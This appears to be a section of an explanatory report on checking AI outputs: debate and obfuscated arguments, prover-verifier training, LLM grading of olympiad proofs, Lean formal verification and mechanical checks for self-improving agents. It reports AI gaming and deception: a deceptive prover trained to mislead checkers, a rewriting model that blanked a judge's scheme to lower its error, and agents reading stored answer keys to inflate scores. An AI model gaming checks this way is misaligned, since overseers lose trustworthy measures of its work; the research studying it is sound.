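How often a critic invents errors depends partly on its training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics could agree or disagree and were not trained to win, and most of their mistakes were approving wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic only when the judge rejected the solution. Some versions of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did.

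### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, one that both debaters know is wrong even though neither can find the flaw.

A standard example uses a number N that is the product of two enormous primes. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor of N. A quick test shows both debaters that N is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding a factor would take far too long, so the honest debater has to guess which range to challenge and will probably pick one where the claim is true.

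One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) proved that an honest debater with modest computing power can then win even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters can no longer save work by expanding only the disputed part.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the shortcut and change the opponent's task. The opponent, called the estimator, does not have to locate the flaw:

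1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. That claim becomes the next one to split.
4. After a set number of rounds, the judge decides the last claim directly.

The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of an error in the estimates and loses when it gets the direction wrong, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. Before the last round, an error is an inconsistency between the estimator's new probabilities and its earlier ones.

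If exactly one of the ten claims about N is false, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover cannot identify the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, whose estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it splits that claim into ten in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

The cost falls on honest provers whose arguments need every step to hold. If each of 100 necessary steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong with a probability of anything up to 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

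probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

A chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. The claim that most studies find a drug effective has a ρ of 4 if two thirds of them do. With d rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed expected reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For three rounds this is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but one in 100 million when ρ is 100. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.)

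In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest prover gains little even if its argument is unstable, so when the method fails, it rejects sound arguments rather than accepting false ones. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes argues that this does not solve the original examples, where the difficulty was telling honest but delicate arguments from obfuscated ones, because the method rejects both. The guarantee also assumes that the estimator can draw on the same abilities as the prover. Irving agrees that a much stronger prover could hide a flaw from the estimator.

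Nobody has yet shown that models can learn this form of debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports training Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, the 1-billion-parameter prover barely changed, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can achieve, but they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

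### Solutions written for a weak checker

Another approach is to train the solver to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
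2. A larger model practises in two roles. As an honest prover, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. As a deceptive prover, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and train it again.

The deceptive prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses, and the next round of training corrects some of them. The honest prover then gains less from tricks and more from steps that a small model can follow. Over the rounds, the honest prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also got better at judging the honest prover's solutions but worse at judging the deceptive prover's, so training against a model verifier did not protect them from solutions written to mislead.

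Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check reduced its accuracy. A model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only to reach the right answer solved more problems than the honest prover, but its solutions became harder to follow. A developer might accept some loss of accuracy where an unnoticed error would be serious. The method also needs known answers to train the verifier, so a developer would have to hope that the model still writes clearly on questions without them.

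Asking for a tidier layout does not replace this training. When Kenton and colleagues had the solver write numbered steps of limited length, without a critic, its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell quickly. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, numbered steps also lowered error verifiability on grade-school maths.

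## Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion

Critics and debaters can point out a flaw, but a model still has to judge whether the flaw is real. For some claims, a mechanical check, such as running a program or comparing a quotation with its source, can replace that judgment. Mathematical proofs are the main hard case because one invalid step can ruin a proof even if every other step is correct and the writing is polished, and there is often no final answer to compare with an answer key.

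### Grading olympiad proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested how well models grade written proofs. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that carried a known point deduction under the marking scheme. Two experts independently annotated the resulting 48 solutions, which had grades from 0 to 7.

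The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

kappa = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen if their grades were unrelated. A six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

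The experts' kappa was 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. The study covers 20 models, and none of those tested on these solutions matched the experts. Even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, they all stayed below the 0.70 sometimes treated as acceptable for automated scoring in education. The table shows four models that had both aids, using the most common grade from 16 attempts. The typical error is the root mean squared error.

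| Grader | Kappa | Typical error in points | Average excess in points | Kappa with MABGrader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, compared with each other | 0.76 | 1.09 | about 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | 2.13 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 2.50 | +1.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +1.81 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 3.05 | +2.15 | 0.35 |

Three of the four models graded too generously, and even the best made grading errors about twice as large as the experts' disagreements. The comparison is a little uneven because it compares the models with the reference grades and the experts with each other. It also covers only six problems, with errors that people planted, and stronger models are now available.

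The reference solution and marking scheme raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 8B, did better without them, apparently because they could not follow the reference and made up claims. Without either aid, a judge has to find a correct solution itself before it can grade the attempt, and the best kappa was 0.53. This figure is more relevant to research mathematics, because a new theorem has no reference solution or marking scheme.

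The last column shows MABGrader, a method from Ospanov and colleagues. The model writes a case for each of the eight possible grades, then rates how fair each case is, returning more often to grades that look promising or that it has rarely examined. This helped Gemini and Qwen a great deal and DeepSeek hardly at all. Plausible explanations often make judges more lenient, and the method may help because it also produces explanations for low grades. MABGrader needs a reference solution, so it cannot grade a proof of something new.

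### Checking a proof in pieces

A long proof is hard to check partly because a step may depend on something established many pages earlier. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite a proof so that each part can be checked alone:

1. The model splits the proof into small blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, all in ordinary language.
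2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the results it cites from other blocks are correct.
3. A further call to the model decides which of the reported faults are serious enough to matter.
4. The whole process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set could not contain both d and −d. This was later used as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That does not follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The checker noticed the difference when the two statements were next to each other in one block.

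On Hard2Verify, the benchmark of competition proofs with labelled faulty steps, eight runs of this method found about 90% of the faulty steps. Eight runs of an ordinary judge found about as many, but the new method raised 28% fewer false alarms. A harder test used 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed an error. The new method again did better than the ordinary judge, yet both missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. (These tests used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini.)

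The third test came from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research and refereed the AI systems' proofs. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, a single run found 66% of the errors the referees had reported, compared with 54% for the ordinary judge. About three quarters of the complaints were justified in both cases. The set has only 24 errors, so the difference is about three. Only 3 of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to show how often the method would reject a correct proof.

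Splitting alone does not explain the gain, because the model did worse than the full method when Barkallah and colleagues had it grade the original steps one by one. Rewriting the proof helped even when a single call checked all of it, so making each block's premises explicit probably matters more than making the pieces small. But a model may repair or distort a step as it rewrites, so a proof that passes may still be wrong.

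### Training a model to verify proofs

Developers can also train a verifier on proofs that experts have labelled. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained Qwen3 30B this way, rewarding each verdict that matched the human label. They tested it on competition proofs and on solutions to problems with a numerical answer. Half of those solutions had the right answer.

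| Judge | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer | Right-answer solutions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 23% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Ordinary prompt, after training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| Strict prompt, no training | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |

Training greatly improved the results on proofs, but a strict prompt worked about as well without training. On the numerical problems, training mainly made the judge reject more solutions. Its discriminability (d'), calculated from these figures, fell from 0.60 to 0.32, while its acceptance threshold rose sharply. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. But the solutions it accepted were hardly more likely to be right. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest the model learned to spot faults of style,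 such as missing justifications, more than mathematical errors.

The labelled data may have encouraged this, because a verifier trained on such data can earn rewards without following the argument. A trivial rule was right on 65% of the test proofs from the same collection, ahead of GPT-4.1. It accepted a proof only if the problem did not mention a triangle and the proof contained a row of three dashes. Models often fail at geometry, and the stronger models in the collection tended to separate sections with dashes.

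*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) rewards a verifier for its analysis as well as its verdict. A second model compares the analysis with an expert's, and the reward is higher when they agree. The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 82.1, well above GPT-5.5's at a very high reasoning setting.

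Requiring eight acceptances catches more faulty proofs but also rejects more sound ones. If each pass had an independent 40% chance of detecting a fault, all eight would miss it only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). If each pass also had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the system would reject 34% of sound proofs (1 − 0.95⁸). Passes by one model are not independent, so the real gain in detection is smaller, and a fault that the model never detects will always get through.

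Programs that check proofs can also supply training labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a small verifier on proofs in ordinary language, with labels based on versions written in Lean, a language that a computer can check. In its benchmark, a proof counts as correct if the Lean version passes and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match, so the result still depends partly on a model's opinion.

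### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains the exact statement of a theorem and a proof in code. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. To cancel x from both sides of an equation, for instance, the author must supply a proof that x is not zero. Writing "x is clearly not zero" has no effect on the verdict, however confident or elegant the sentence is, because the kernel does not use it.

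Until recently, few proofs were formally checked because people had to translate them by hand. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Such projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that people have already put into Lean.

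A prominent test came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It had 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to referee by reading. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The communities had checked four things:

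1. **The statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** The community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof.

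*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because Lean lets an author declare new axioms, so a proof could assume what it was supposed to prove. One independent checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another took just over three.

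### Can the checker be wrong?

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's had been fixed a week earlier, so a current copy would have caught the false proof. Developers fixed the kernel soon after the fault was reported. Checkers with a common origin can share errors, as language models can. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because part of its code was translated from the kernel's.

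Lean's developers responded with checkers that are proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote together with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. The remaining risk lies mostly in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language, which reduces that risk because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Both were among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

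Some people worried that AI agents would look for bugs in Lean when they could not find a proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

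for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Somebody would notice this mistake, because no proof could pass. A faulty statement is more dangerous when it is true and easy to prove. Suppose somebody requires the numbers to be positive but also adds the condition c < a by mistake. Then cⁿ is always smaller than aⁿ + bⁿ, and the kernel will correctly accept a short proof of something that is not Fermat's theorem.

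Mismatches occur in practice. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, according to Xena, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. For one paper, on a 1960 conjecture in algebra, the code proved a corollary instead of the conjecture. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

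The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its formal statement, that every zero of the zeta function outside a known list has real part ½, fits on two lines and uses definitions from Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Other statements need far more code. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

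### Checks outside mathematics

The same idea applies to any claim with consequences that a program can observe. You et al. call a judge that gathers such evidence an agentic judge. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching for a document, records the result and uses it to decide what to check next or what verdict to give. A panel that only votes is not agentic, because voting adds no evidence. An agentic judge can gather evidence that an ordinary judge lacks, and a tool's result can be decisive even when a model chooses the tool.

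| Claim | Possible check | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program works | Run it on test cases | The tests may leave out important cases |
| An agent updated a customer's record | Read the record afterwards | The customer may have wanted a different change |
| Average sales rose by 8% | Recalculate from the data | The data may be wrong or incomplete |
| A report recommends a treatment | Find the passage in the report | The report may be out of date |

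Running code is the closest equivalent of the Lean kernel, but a test covers only the inputs it uses. A faulty program can therefore pass every test its evaluator writes, as one did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Tests can also check the wrong property. If a test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The evaluator also has to think of checking that the output contains the same items as the input.

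A judge can check a report against sources by splitting it into separate claims, looking for a passage that supports each claim, and flagging those without one. A program can confirm that a quotation or number appears in the source. A person or a model usually has to decide whether a paraphrase means the same thing as the source, but that is a much narrower question than whether the whole report is good.

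Checking citations alone can miss errors in a proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three First Proof questions. All eight were wrong. A program matched 16 of the 22 citations in these proofs to real papers, and none of the other six was confirmed as invented. But every proof relied on an important claim that it did not support. In one, Gemini called a false claim "a fundamental result", gave no citation for it, and reasoned correctly from there.

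A second tool looked for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a model whether the claim needed support. It found the problem in four of the eight proofs, with no false alarms. The errors it missed included real theorems applied where their conditions did not hold, and a citation check would miss these too. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the gap does not depend on the model. Source matching can catch unsupported claims presented as common knowledge only if every important claim must have a source or an argument.

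Tools have not consistently improved judges. You et al. compared five agentic judges with ordinary judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly concern which answer people prefer, and running code or searching for documents may not help much with that. Tool outputs can also mislead judges, as the badly worded ones in *Who Verifies the Tools?* did.

### Fixed checks for self-improving agents

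Mechanical checks matter more when a system keeps any change that raises its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. In an early version, the rewriting model replaced the judge's whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the scoring program recorded a 3 every time. Because the judge had previously been too generous, this lowered its average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty instructions as an improvement.

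Wahi's later system applies a change only if it passes a set of mechanical checks and a model also approves it. The model cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. The system then measures the pass rate again and keeps the change only if the rate has not fallen. No component can both propose a change and apply it.

Other safeguards deal with cheating. Some agents had found stored answer keys and scored 100% when their true pass rate was 68%, so agents now run in an environment that does not contain the answers. The system also includes cases that agents can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

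This is a field report on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows what can go wrong but gives little idea of how often. It also contains good examples of fixed rules that failed. The rule that recorded a 3 for every missing rating was as mechanical as any of the later safeguards. Another rule accepted an extract from a contract only if

(words shared with the reference) / (words in either one) ≥ 0.5.

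If the reference passage has 20 words and an agent returns only the nine that matter, the answer scores 0.45 and fails even though it is correct. A wrong label can do more damage. In one case, the system deleted correct compliance rules to make its answers match a corrupted label.

Some of the measurements also depend on a model's opinion. For tasks with free-form answers, an LLM judge decides whether each case passes, so its errors affect the rule that compares pass rates. Wahi also kept a model in the approval step because no mechanical rule could tell whether a new instruction was a general lesson or only repeated a training case.

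### Questions with no mechanical check

Some questions, such as forecasts for 2030, can't be checked mechanically yet, but a developer can test the same judge on forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Other questions, such as what two people said in an unrecorded meeting, depend on evidence that no longer exists or that the judge isn't allowed to access. A tool can't recover that evidence, so the judge should return "cannot decide" as its verdict.

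More evidence would not settle other questions, because their answers depend on a standard that people have to choose. Lean can show that a theorem is true without showing that it is interesting, and a mathematician would not learn why the Riemann hypothesis holds from 17 million lines of checked code. Tests can show that a program works even if its code is too confusing to maintain. Judges on the same court can agree on the facts and the wording of a law and still disagree about how it applies.

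Many practical questions are only partly checkable by a program. For a treatment plan, a program can compare the dose with the official prescribing information and check for known drug interactions, but it can't decide whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects to a particular patient.
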